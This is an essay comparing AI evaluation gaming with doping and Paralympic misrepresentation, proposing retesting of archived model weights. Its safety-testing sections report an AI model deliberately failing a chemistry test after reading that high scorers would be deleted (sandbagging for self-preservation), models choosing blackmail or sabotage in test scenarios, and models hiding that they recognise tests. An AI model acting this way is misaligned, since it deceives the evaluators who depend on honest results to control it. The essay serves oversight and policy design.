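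The gain from gaming can also depend on how many rivals do it. *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi, 2013) extends the doping game to any number of equally good athletes. In the model, athletes who dope take the top places, clean athletes take the rest, and luck decides the order within each group. The table below applies it to three developers who share a total profit of $120 million. The table shows what a developer gains by gaming, before any penalty, under three ways of dividing that profit.

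| Profit for 1st, 2nd and 3rd place ($ millions) | Neither rival games | One rival games | Both rivals game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 40, 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 120, 0, 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 60, 60, 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

When profits fall in equal steps, as in the first row, a developer's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Every developer games the test unless the expected penalty exceeds $40 million, in which case none do. Haugen and colleagues prove that this all-or-nothing result holds for any number of players, provided they all face the same expected penalty.

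If the winner takes everything, gaming is most tempting when rivals are honest. With three developers and an expected penalty of $50 million, two could game the tests while the third does better by staying honest than by gaming too. Hays and colleagues make a similar winner-take-all assumption in their study of copied models.

In the third row, gaming spreads. Suppose the expected penalty is $25 million. A developer that expects honest rivals would gain only $20 million by gaming, so it stays honest. If it expects both rivals to game, it would gain $40 million, so it games too. Everyone staying honest and everyone gaming are therefore both stable outcomes under the same rules. This row could describe a market where customers use a public ranking to shortlist two developers, so each developer mainly needs to avoid coming last. Convincing developers that their rivals are honest might then be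 enough to prevent gaming, and is much easier than raising the expected penalty to $40 million.

### What could weaken the dilemma

Only a few developers compete at the top of the market, which could make it easier for them to police one another. Small numbers alone don't solve the problem, since two developers were enough to produce it in the first example. Fink and Smith argue that contestants can enforce unofficial norms among themselves if they can easily watch and punish one another, and they offer evidence from the Tour de France, where cyclists ride side by side for hours. AI developers can examine one another's models closely when the weights are public, but otherwise they see little of how a rival trained its model. They can publish criticism, as Cohere's researchers did with Meta's private testing, though readers will wonder about a competitor's motives.

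A small group of developers might also compete less directly. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites earlier work in which competition encouraged developers to make different kinds of models. If developer A specialises in programming and developer B in customer service, a higher score wins A fewer of B's customers than it would if their models were alike. But each specialism can have its own ranking, which its developers would have the same reason to game.

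Developers also compete again with every new release, which could help more. Suppose A and B both stay honest until one catches the other gaming, after which they both game for good. Gaming brings $10 million now and, once the rival notices, costs $10 million in every later round. If rivals always notice, honesty holds as long as each developer values profit in the next round at least half as much as profit today. That threshold rises to 71% if rivals notice 40% of the time, and to 91% if they notice 10% of the time. A company that has fallen behind and needs a successful release this year may not value future profit that much.

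A promise not to game a test does little unless someone can check it. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and *The Benchmark Trap* reports that the company agreed only verbally not to train its new model on it. OpenAI may well have kept its word, but its rivals couldn't verify that, so the promise gave them little reason to change what they did.

Damage to a developer's reputation works like a penalty that buyers impose, so it too depends on detection. Meta's reputation suffered because people could download Maverick and compare it with the version on the Arena. Contracts can make this penalty larger and more certain. Tietzel and Muller mention sponsorship deals that end at once if an athlete tests positive, and a large customer could demand a similar clause from an AI developer.

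When buyers suspect gaming but can't tell who is doing it, their distrust can push honest developers to game too. If buyers assume that every score is five points too high, they will subtract five points from honest scores as well. An honest developer then looks worse than it is, so it has to inflate its score by five points to be judged accurately.

Customers who run their own tests weaken the dilemma most directly, because they reduce the value of a high public score even if nobody catches a cheat. A bank can try several models on its own documents, which no developer has seen. In the first example, gaming wins $20 million of business and costs $10 million. If customers who account for half the spending ignored public scores, the gain would fall to $10 million and gaming would no longer be profitable. If gaming cost only $2 million, though, customers who account for 90% of the spending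 would have to ignore the scores for the same effect. A bank that tests only the top two models in a public ranking still gives developers a reason to game that ranking.

Private testing also does much less for safety. A bank has good reason to test whether a model can read a mortgage contract, but very little reason to pay to test whether it would help a stranger make a weapon.

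## Safety tests: training to pass and underperforming on purpose

Customers have little reason to pay for safety tests, so developers and a few outside evaluators do most of them. As O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that ties safeguards and release decisions to risk thresholds, and they use test results to judge whether a model has crossed one. A developer therefore has reason to want a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, which would let it release the model with fewer safeguards. It wants a high score on tests of behaviour, such as whether the model deceives its users.

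Safeguards reduce sales. In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names, Mythos 5.1 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.1 scored lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks did not involve hacking.

Sometimes a dangerous ability is also a selling point. In the same release, Anthropic said the two versions had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released, which is both a warning to regulators and an advertisement to companies that want to find their own security flaws. Few customers want knowledge of nerve agents, so developers have a clearer incentive to score low on tests of it.

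### Who pays for a false pass

Suppose an accurate score would require a developer to add safeguards that cost it $30 million. A falsely low score saves that money but raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, an expected harm of $100 million. If lawsuits and lost business would make the developer bear a tenth of that harm, its expected loss is $10 million, so it still gains $20 million overall, while everyone else bears the remaining $90 million of expected harm.

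When every developer inflates its benchmark scores, the gains cancel out, so developers would be better off if they all stopped. If two developers both hide their models' dangers, however, each keeps its $20 million and the public faces both risks. Clean sprinters want drug tests because doping rivals hurt them, but these developers have no such reason to want safety tests. They would have one if a disaster at either company badly hurt the other, perhaps by leading to strict regulation of the whole industry. In this example, each would prefer that both tested honestly once the risk from a rival's model costs each of them more than $20 million.

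### Training on cases like the test

A developer can raise a model's good-behaviour score by training it on cases that resemble the test. The best evidence on what this achieves comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mostly used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had done the basic training of both before it published the test, so that training could not have included published descriptions of it.

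In the test's fictional scenarios, a model works alone with tools such as email. It has a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to reach it: blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time. The researchers then had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept the responses in which it behaved well, and trained the model on those. They also tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

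| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like cases in which the model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone had little effect. The rate fell from 15% to 3% when the researchers added instructions that made the model discuss its values while writing the examples, then deleted those instructions before training on the result.

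The models in the bottom two rows had similarly good results, but they differed on a broader set of automated audits. On these audits, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic had used test-like cases to train two commercial models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Anthropic had changed other parts of its safety training by then, so the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 has several possible causes.

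A buyer who relies on an inflated maths score will notice when the model gets sums wrong. But training a model to pass a safety test can leave the misbehaviour in place while the test stops detecting it, which is why Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky. They still consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as one known trick for getting past a model's refusals.

Choosing material unlike the test wasn't enough by itself, either. Claude had also rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Anthropic did all of this work on its own models with its own audits, but the findings are easier to believe because they are unflattering to a product it had already released.

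### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave well because it can tell it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) stresses that evaluation awareness need only mean that behaviour depends on the measurement setting, not that the model is aware in any philosophical sense. According to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the British AI Security Institute measures evaluation awareness by asking models to tell tests from real use and by counting how often they mention a test without prompting.

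Models are good at telling tests from real use when researchers ask them directly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested 12 models on transcripts of both kinds. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models also scored well above 0.5.

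Models mention that they suspect a test much less often than they recognize one. O'Brien cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, mentioned a test in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation.

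Some researchers therefore look for signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that researchers found unstated awareness in Anthropic's Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports internal signs of awareness in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A transcript counts only if the internal evidence connects the model's suspicion to a real choice it made. The methods behind the 6.5% and 43% figures differ too much to treat the increase as a trend.

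The 43% is worrying, but cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the suspicion changed those choices. Researchers can measure such effects. Apollo Research describes a joint project with OpenAI that edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing its remarks about a possible test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the edited reasoning is a fair guide to how o3 acts when it doesn't suspect a test, the unedited test missed nearly half of its misbehaviour.

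According to *The Evaluation Differential*, the training that OpenAI and Apollo used against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

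A test can still be a fair sample of a model's behaviour when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that if the task itself causes the suspicion, and real users set the same tasks, the model should be equally suspicious in real use.

### Weak elicitation

A developer can get a low score for dangerous capabilities by putting little effort into testing the model. To find out what a model can do, evaluators have to write good instructions, supply suitable tools, allow many attempts and sometimes train the model further on the task, a process researchers call elicitation.

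Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult hacking task on 5% of attempts. Evaluators who allow ten attempts have a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, and those who allow 50 have a 92% chance. A developer that stops at ten therefore has a 60% chance of being able to report truthfully that the model failed every time.

Deliberately weak elicitation is hard to tell from honest effort because honest evaluators also run out of time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers get days with a model instead of weeks, often through a single connection, shared with other testers, that limits how much they can run. One evaluation company that wanted to build a harder hacking test found that a single unpublished software flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. A short, cheap test might mean that the developer was rushing to market or that it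 preferred not to know what the model could do, and the published result would be the same in either case.

One partial check is to compare the effort a developer puts into different tests. If it gives a model 50 attempts and special tools on a programming benchmark that it advertises, but one attempt and no tools on a hacking test, it should have to explain why. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to read a model's raw reasoning, train the model further and test versions with weaker safeguards. It also wants them to have any form of access the developer's own testers used. Evaluators could then repeat the developer's tests with more effort and see whether the scores rise.

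### Results before and after safeguards

A model that refuses every question about chemical weapons gets the same score as a model that knows nothing about them, but the difference matters if someone gets around the refusals or steals the model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that developers should report dangerous-capability results both before and after they apply safeguards.

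They tried the idea on four models of the time. To measure knowledge, they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
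| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 would have seemed equally dangerous if judged only by their knowledge scores. Compliance rates alone would have put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 scored far higher on knowledge and would be more dangerous if stolen.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so their knowledge scores are a stand-in. Independent testers had similar trouble in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to an older model on about 8% of the tasks in one collection of tests. The testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on almost all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public, so these testers could not measure what the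 model knew without its safeguards.

Access has since improved a little, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can now apply to use the current Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer might fear that publishing exact scores would help criminals choose which model to steal. Bowen and colleagues would accept, as a minimum, a statement of whether the model exceeds a preset danger threshold.

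### Athletes who gain by seeming less able

A developer that wants a low score is more like an athlete who underperforms on purpose in Paralympic classification than one who dopes to perform better. Officials called classifiers examine athletes and group them with others whose impairments affect performance to a similar degree. An athlete who holds back during the examination may end up competing against people with more severe impairments.

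Paralympic classifiers need to see an athlete's maximum effort but don't know what the maximum is. Makitov, Vanlandewijck and McNamee point out in *Intentional Misrepresentation of abilities in Paralympic sport* that nerves, unfamiliar surroundings or a misunderstood instruction can also cause a weak performance. AI evaluators have the same difficulty when a model fails, because they may have found its limit or may have prompted it badly.

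The International Paralympic Committee's *International Standard for Intentional Misrepresentation* (IPC, 2025) makes it an offence to intentionally mislead the officials who classify athletes, by action or omission. Examples include underperforming on purpose, tiring oneself before the examination in order to deceive, and concealing medication. The default ban is four years, with a normal range of 12 months to life, and a third offence brings a life ban. Athletes who confess before they hear of an investigation can have their ban cut by up to half if there is no other reliable evidence against them. Federations have ten years to bring a case, or two years from discovering the offence if that is later. The standard took effect on 1 January 2025, and on 1 July 2026 for winter sports.

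A federation now has to show only that misrepresentation is more likely than not, whereas the IPC once had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Under that earlier standard, IPC (2016) announced that it had investigated 16 swimmers who were slower in front of classifiers than in other races, and had reviewed more than 80 athletes' files across six sports. It charged nobody, and accepted that uneven race times could have innocent causes.

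Better evidence can lead to punishment. Makitov and colleagues describe how the sitting volleyball authorities suspended a player in 2021 after comparing video of the player's classification with video of competition and hearing testimony from the player and the team. But punishment is rare. IPC's *Board of Appeal of Classification Decisions* names one person in athletics, who received a two-year ban in 2021. IFCPF, the federation for football played by people with cerebral palsy, lists seven people with bans of one or two years, including a coach.

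Nobody has good figures for how many athletes underperform on purpose without being caught. In *The Development of Evidence-Based Classification of Vision Impairment in Judo*, 94% of an expert panel agreed that some judo athletes misrepresent their sight, but this is not an estimate of how many do. The panel's favourite remedy was less subjective testing. It also strongly supported unannounced tests, and most members thought holding national federations accountable would help at least moderately.

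Deuble, Connick and colleagues tried to develop an objective test in *Using temporal and spatial features of a reciprocal tapping task*. Under Fitts' law, when people tap back and forth between two targets as fast as they can, the time per tap rises almost linearly with the difficulty of the task, measured as log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance between the targets and W is their width. People who pretend to be slow have trouble reproducing this relationship.

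The researchers taught 49 non-disabled volunteers about the law, then asked them to tap both at full speed and at least 20% slower. They offered $100 to whoever faked it best. At a middling threshold, a statistical model that used the fit to the line and the precision of the taps caught 90% to 96% of the faked efforts and wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of the honest efforts.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 athletes are faking, and the test catches 96% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 48 athletes who are faking and 19 who are not, so a flagged athlete has a 72% chance of faking. That would meet the current standard of proof but not the old one. If only 10 of the 1,000 are faking, the chance drops to about a third, which would meet neither standard. The researchers had not yet tried the test on athletes with impaired coordination, the group it is meant for.

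AI evaluators could look for the same kind of irregularity, such as a model failing easy questions on a dangerous subject but answering harder ones correctly. This would catch clumsy underperformance but would be less useful against a developer that had trained its model to fail convincingly. Researchers have already trained models to hit a chosen score.

Paralympic officials have a great advantage over AI evaluators because athletes have to show their real ability in order to win, usually in front of cameras. A developer can profit from a model for years before its dangerous abilities appear in public, and by then someone may already have used them.

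### The developer's choices and the model's

Breaking the Paralympic rule requires intent to mislead. A coach who tells an athlete to hold back also breaks it, even though the coach takes no part in the examination. A developer that orders a weak test, or trains its model to hide an ability, is in much the same position as that coach, and a fine or a ban can make doing so less attractive.

A model can also underperform when nobody has told it to. O'Brien describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo gave to o3, with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted answers that failed the test, although no one had instructed it to preserve itself. The researchers invented the note, so the episode is evidence that o3 could do this, but not of how often it would in an ordinary test. Still, the developer in such a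 case would unintentionally publish a false score.

A penalty can only affect what the developer trains and checks. It can't deter the model, which has no money or career to lose. Strict liability, as used in anti-doping, would hold the developer responsible for the false score regardless of what it knew, giving it a good reason to look for underperformance before anyone else did. But the developer might find underperformance hard to detect reliably, and punishing it for something it could not have found would mainly encourage it to run fewer tests.

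What regulators penalise also matters. If they punished developers whenever a model mentioned that it was in a test, the easiest response would be to train the model not to mention it. Evaluators would lose a useful warning, and the model would otherwise behave as before. Opus 4.6 recognised more tests than its predecessor but said so less often. Such training would produce this pattern, but the figures alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

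A better rule would require the kind of experiment that OpenAI and Apollo ran on o3, in which researchers suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and measure how much worse it behaves. The developer would have to publish the difference and could face a penalty for skipping the experiment or misreporting the result. Outsiders can check the result only if they can edit the model's reasoning or alter its internal activity, as evaluators embedded in the company might. If the developer also keeps an archived copy of the model, outsiders can repeat the experiment later with better methods.

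## Retesting stored samples, from the London Olympics to archived AI models

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has kept an archive of athletes' samples since the Athens Games of 2004. The IOC's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme* explains that it stores samples after each Games so that laboratories can analyse them again when they have better methods or new information. An athlete who doped and passed the original test may therefore be caught years later by a method that did not exist during the Games.

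### The London samples

Officials had eight years to find doping violations in the samples stored from the 2012 London Games. The limit is now ten years. The IOC began the retests and in 2018 handed them to the International Testing Agency, a new body that runs anti-doping programmes for sports organisations. According to the agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*, laboratories retested 2,727 of roughly 4,000 stored samples. The retests uncovered 73 doping violations, and the IOC withdrew 31 medals.

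The 5,000 tests done at the time of the Games had found only seven positives, according to *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (Wassong, 2026), a history of Olympic anti-doping policy.

Most of the 73 violations were found with a test that didn't exist in 2012. The body breaks steroids down into chemicals called metabolites, which leave in the urine. Chemists discovered metabolites of several steroids that stay detectable for much longer than the ones laboratories had been looking for. The athletes had no way to plan for the methods available in 2016. Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues conclude in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results* that the athletes had timed their drug use so that the methods used in 2012 would miss it.

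The testers chose samples by considering the risk of doping in each sport and country, information from investigations, and the condition of the sample. They retested 135 of the 138 weightlifting samples and found 36 violations. In swimming and the other aquatic sports, 483 retests found one. The Bridge, an Indian sports website, reported that the first 500 or so retests, which the IOC ran during investigations into Russian doping, led to 48 violations. The remaining 2,000 or more added only 25. Because officials focused on the samples they thought most likely to show doping, the overall rate of 73 violations in 2,727 retests is a poor guide to how common doping was.

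### Medals, and whether retesting deters

The IOC first retested samples from the 2008 Beijing Games six months after they ended, using a new test for a form of the blood-boosting hormone EPO. It caught six athletes, two of them medallists. Before the 2016 Rio Games, it chose 1,053 Beijing samples for a much larger retesting programme. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues count 65 Beijing athletes caught by retests, while Wassong gives 54 positives. Weightlifting again stood out. According to *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, retests caught 61 of the 515 weightlifters who competed in Beijing and London, nearly one in eight.

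The IOC timed its retests of Beijing and London samples to keep cheats out of the Rio Olympics. It reported that 41 athletes who were eligible for Rio had been suspended as a result.

Kolliari-Turner and colleagues also collected the 134 doping violations known to have affected medals at the Summer Olympics from 1968 to 2012. Retests accounted for 76, or 57%, even though the IOC had stored samples from only the last three of those Games. Officials caught 35 at the time, and the other 23 involved doping from before the Games that was discovered later. The retest cases took an average of 6.8 years to become public.

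Retesting catches dopers, but it's much less clear that it deters them. Athletes had known about the archive since 2004, and the first Beijing retests had already caught two medallists, yet retests still caught 28 medallists from London. Nobody knows how many athletes would have doped without stored samples, so some critics go a little too far when they conclude that storage hardly deters anyone. The big wave of retests also came after London, so an athlete in 2012 could reasonably have considered the risk remote.

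The Rio results are more encouraging. In January the International Testing Agency (2026) said retests of Rio samples had produced ten positives, and in March it announced another. AP's *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* reported that one of the athletes had won a bronze medal. The number is low because the retests had less of an advantage over the original tests. Rio's laboratory already had the new steroid test in 2016, as the International Testing Agency (2023) explained when it launched the programme.

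This explains why the retests found so little. It doesn't explain why the original tests found only six positives, even though Rio's laboratory used the better method from the start. The retests brought the total to 17, compared with 80 for London. Some athletes had probably become more cautious. Others weren't there, because the IOC had suspended the 41 and the athletics federation had barred nearly all Russian track and field athletes. Some may have switched to drugs that even the new methods miss.

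The process remains slow. In September 2026 the Court of Arbitration for Sport annulled the result of a Belarusian wrestler who had finished 15th in Rio ten years earlier, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*. Cases can also fail on appeal. Wassong reports that the IOC retested 311 samples after the 2014 Sochi Winter Games and charged 43 athletes, 30 of whom appealed successfully.

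### When to open the freezer

An agency that waits longer will have better methods, but storage uses up money that could have paid for tests. Goetsch and Salzmann (2018), in *The Role of Ex Post Audits in Doping Enforcement*, study this choice. In their model, the agency announces a retest date T, measured from the competition, and the probability q that it will retest a sample. The athlete then decides how heavily to dope. A retest catches the athlete with probability

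p = (x / γ) × (T / β)

Here x is the amount of doping, γ is the most the athlete could take, and β is the time science needs to perfect the test. If the athlete takes half the maximum and the agency waits half of β, a retest has a 25% chance of success.

Doping raises the athlete's income every year until a retest exposes it. The athlete then loses the extra income and pays a fine. To deter doping, the agency needs both a high chance of retesting and a good test, so it wants q × T to be as large as possible. Suppose it has a budget of M per sample, a year's storage costs s and a retest costs k. Leaving interest aside, it can afford to retest a share q = (M − sT) / k of the samples. The product q × T is largest when

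T = M / 2s

The agency therefore spends half its money on storage and half on retests. A larger fine reduces doping but doesn't change the best date, because the fine isn't in the formula. The price of a retest doesn't change the best date either, since it affects only how many retests the agency can afford.

Suppose the agency has $100 per sample, storage costs $5 a year, a retest costs $200, and a perfect test is 20 years away. The table shows the chance of catching an athlete who took the maximum dose.

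| Years of waiting | Spent on storage | Share of samples retested | Chance that a retest works | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $20 | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | $50 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 16 | $80 | 10% | 80% | 8% |

Goetsch and Salzmann do include interest, but they approximate its effect to get a simple formula, and the approximation is rough over long periods. Money set aside for later would grow in the meantime, so at 5% interest an exact calculation would put the best date in this example at 20 years, and the fine still wouldn't affect it.

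Past a certain budget, the agency in this model either wastes money or makes doping more attractive. A richer agency waits longer to retest, which gives a doped athlete more years of extra income. Goetsch and Salzmann acknowledge that a real agency could spend the surplus on research instead. In a follow-up with two competing athletes, *The Impact of Contest Dynamics on Ex Post Doping Audits*, Goetsch and Salzmann (2019) found that the agency's best strategy did not depend on the size of the prize or on how evenly the athletes were matched.

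The IOC has been less open than the agency in the model. It declined to publish its full plan for the Beijing and London retests, calling such details "useful information for cheaters". But an agency could announce what share of samples it will retest without revealing which ones.

### How much doping does it prevent?

Athletes rate retesting as moderately effective. In *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues (2018) asked 146 German cyclists and track and field athletes to score anti-doping measures from 1 to 5. More retesting of stored samples scored 3.73, which placed it fourth of the 12 measures that both groups rated, behind measures including better detection methods (4.29) and longer bans (4.01). They also cite earlier research in which the risk of a later positive had only half the deterrent effect of the risk of getting caught soon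 after the test.

*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (2025) tries to put a number on deterrence with a computer simulation, which the World Anti-Doping Agency funded. Simulated athletes compete for prize money and decide before each contest whether to dope. Forty per cent weigh up the costs and benefits, 30% follow the people around them, 20% refuse on moral grounds, and 10% may dope by mistake. Testers check the top three finishers and seven others. An ordinary test catches 20% of the doped athletes it covers, while a retest catches 20% after two periods of storage and 40% after eight. The researchers varied the number of retested samples from two to ten and the storage time from two to eight periods, in 20,000 runs. They then fitted a formula to the results:

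percentage of athletes who dope = 44.78 − 0.38√n − 0.62√t

Here n is the number of retested samples and t is the number of storage periods. With the weakest settings (two samples, two periods), the formula gives 43.4%. With the strongest (ten samples, eight periods), it gives 41.8%, a fall of about 1.5 percentage points. The share of athletes caught, calculated with a matching formula, rises from 0.4% to 2.2%. Even though athletes in the model respond to the risk of detection, the most intensive retesting deters very few more of them than the least intensive, while catching about five times as many.

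The first formula also doesn't match the study's own simulation. In the standard scenario, with four samples and four periods, it predicts that 42.8% of athletes dope, but the simulation produced 26.15%. The detection formula is much closer, predicting 1.05% where the simulation produced 0.95%. The constant of 44.78 in the first formula may be a mistake. If the rest of that formula is right, the fall of 1.5 points would still be only about 6% of the simulated doping rate in the standard scenario.

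The researchers reasonably describe their results as indications rather than empirical evidence. Still, their simulation and the cases of the London medallists support the same conclusion. The main argument for retesting is that it catches cheats who would otherwise go undetected.

### What to keep from an AI model

To retest an AI model, an evaluator needs the exact system that produced the published score. The main part is the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The evaluator also needs the software, hidden instructions, tools and safety filters used with them during the test.

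| Stored item | What a later tester could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and surrounding software | Run new tests on the old model | Theft could be disastrous |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Check whether two files are the same model | No use for testing if the file is gone |
| Training-data records | Look for test questions and preparation for the test | The developer can leave things out |
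| Test transcripts | Count attempts and look for deliberate failure | They cover only the runs that someone recorded |

Weights are cheap to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte per month, ten years of storage costs about $5,000. Evaluators can also copy weights exactly and test them as often as they like, whereas a urine sample can run out or degrade. They could therefore retest after six months and then once a year, while the agency in Goetsch and Salzmann's model has to pick one date.

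An archived model can't have been trained on questions written after its archive date, so new questions make contamination easier to expose. Suppose two models both scored 80% on a benchmark in 2026. In 2029, evaluators write 1,000 new questions of the same kind, and one model gets 79% right and the other 65%. Chance would typically shift either result by only about 1.5 points, so leaked questions or narrow preparation probably inflated the second model's old score considerably. If both had fallen to 65%, the new questions might have been harder. Better contamination detectors could add to this evidence.

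With the archived weights, later testers could repeat safety evaluations using better tools and instructions, which might draw out a hacking ability that the original testers missed. Like an athlete's frozen urine, the archived model stays the same as testing methods improve. It may still detect signs that it is in a test, but its developer can no longer train it to pass.

Such a result would show that the original score understated the danger. It wouldn't prove that the developer had hidden anything, because even honest testers in 2026 didn't have the methods of 2029. The London retests screened for substances that were already prohibited in 2012, and a fair AI retest would likewise hold developers to the rules and the standard of reasonable effort that applied at the time of the original test.

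Test transcripts could help distinguish an unlucky result from deliberate gaming. A complete set would include every run, with the model's written reasoning and the evaluator's settings, and would show whether the developer had put less effort into safety tests than into the benchmarks it advertises. Evaluators could also search old reasoning for signs that a model had worked out the right answer and then submitted a wrong one, as OpenAI's o3 did. Transcripts are also the cheapest item to store, and most would do little harm if they leaked.

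### Fingerprints and training records

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight in the model produces a different string. Nobody can reconstruct the model from its fingerprint, so a developer can safely publish the fingerprint on the day of the test.

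If Meta had published a fingerprint of the Maverick version on Chatbot Arena, anyone who downloaded the public version could have seen that the two files differed. A mismatch isn't proof of cheating, because harmless changes, such as storing the model's weights less precisely, also alter the fingerprint. But Meta would have had to explain the difference immediately. Fingerprints are harder to use when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because outsiders can't see which file they are using. An evaluator would have to compute the fingerprint on those computers during the test.

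Training records can also show how a developer got its score. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights during training, and that developers keep enough information for inspectors to verify what happened between snapshots. An inspector could start from one snapshot, repeat the training that followed using the recorded data, and check that the result closely matches the next snapshot. If the developer had trained on test questions and left them out of the records, the results should differ, although a few questions among millions of documents might change the weights too little to notice.

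Repeating a whole training run would cost about as much as the original, so inspectors would have to repeat only a sample of it. If test questions entered during one stretch out of 1,000 and inspectors repeated 20 at random, they would have a 2% chance of including the right one. They would do better to concentrate on the end of training, when the Gaperon team deliberately added test questions to make its Garlic model.

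A full set of saved versions is also expensive to keep. Each version includes extra numbers used in training as well as the weights, so for a trillion-weight model it might take up 12 terabytes. At the same cloud price, storing 1,000 of them would cost nearly $3 million a year. That money could otherwise pay for testing, so it might make sense to keep the full set for a year or two and only the final weights for ten.

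### Who holds the archive

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to keep everything. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so one leading developer evidently considers this practical. But such a promise wouldn't cover a version that a developer enters in a ranking and never releases, which was the kind at issue in the Llama 4 case.

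A developer might delete an archived model to avoid a retest and blame a failed disk. Athletes commit a violation if they evade a test, just as they do if they fail one. An AI rule could likewise treat a missing model as a failed retest. Otherwise, developers would have good reason to delete models they expect to fail.

Evaluators needn't wait years to discover that a file has gone. In 2007 the computer scientists Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski described "proofs of retrievability", which let someone check that a distant computer still holds a file without downloading all of it. A simple check on AI weights could work like this:

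1. During the original test, software cuts the weights into small blocks and computes a fingerprint of each. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one string remains. The evaluator keeps that string.
2. Every few months, the evaluator names some blocks at random.
3. The developer returns those blocks, together with the fingerprints that link them to the final string. It can't fake a block without breaking the link.

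If the developer has lost 1% of the blocks, 460 random requests have only about a 1% chance (0.99^460) of missing the loss. With four-kilobyte blocks, the evaluator would see less than two megabytes of a two-terabyte model, about a millionth of it. A developer could still lose a few blocks without getting caught, so Juels and Kaliski's method also stores some redundant data that the holder can use to rebuild small missing pieces.

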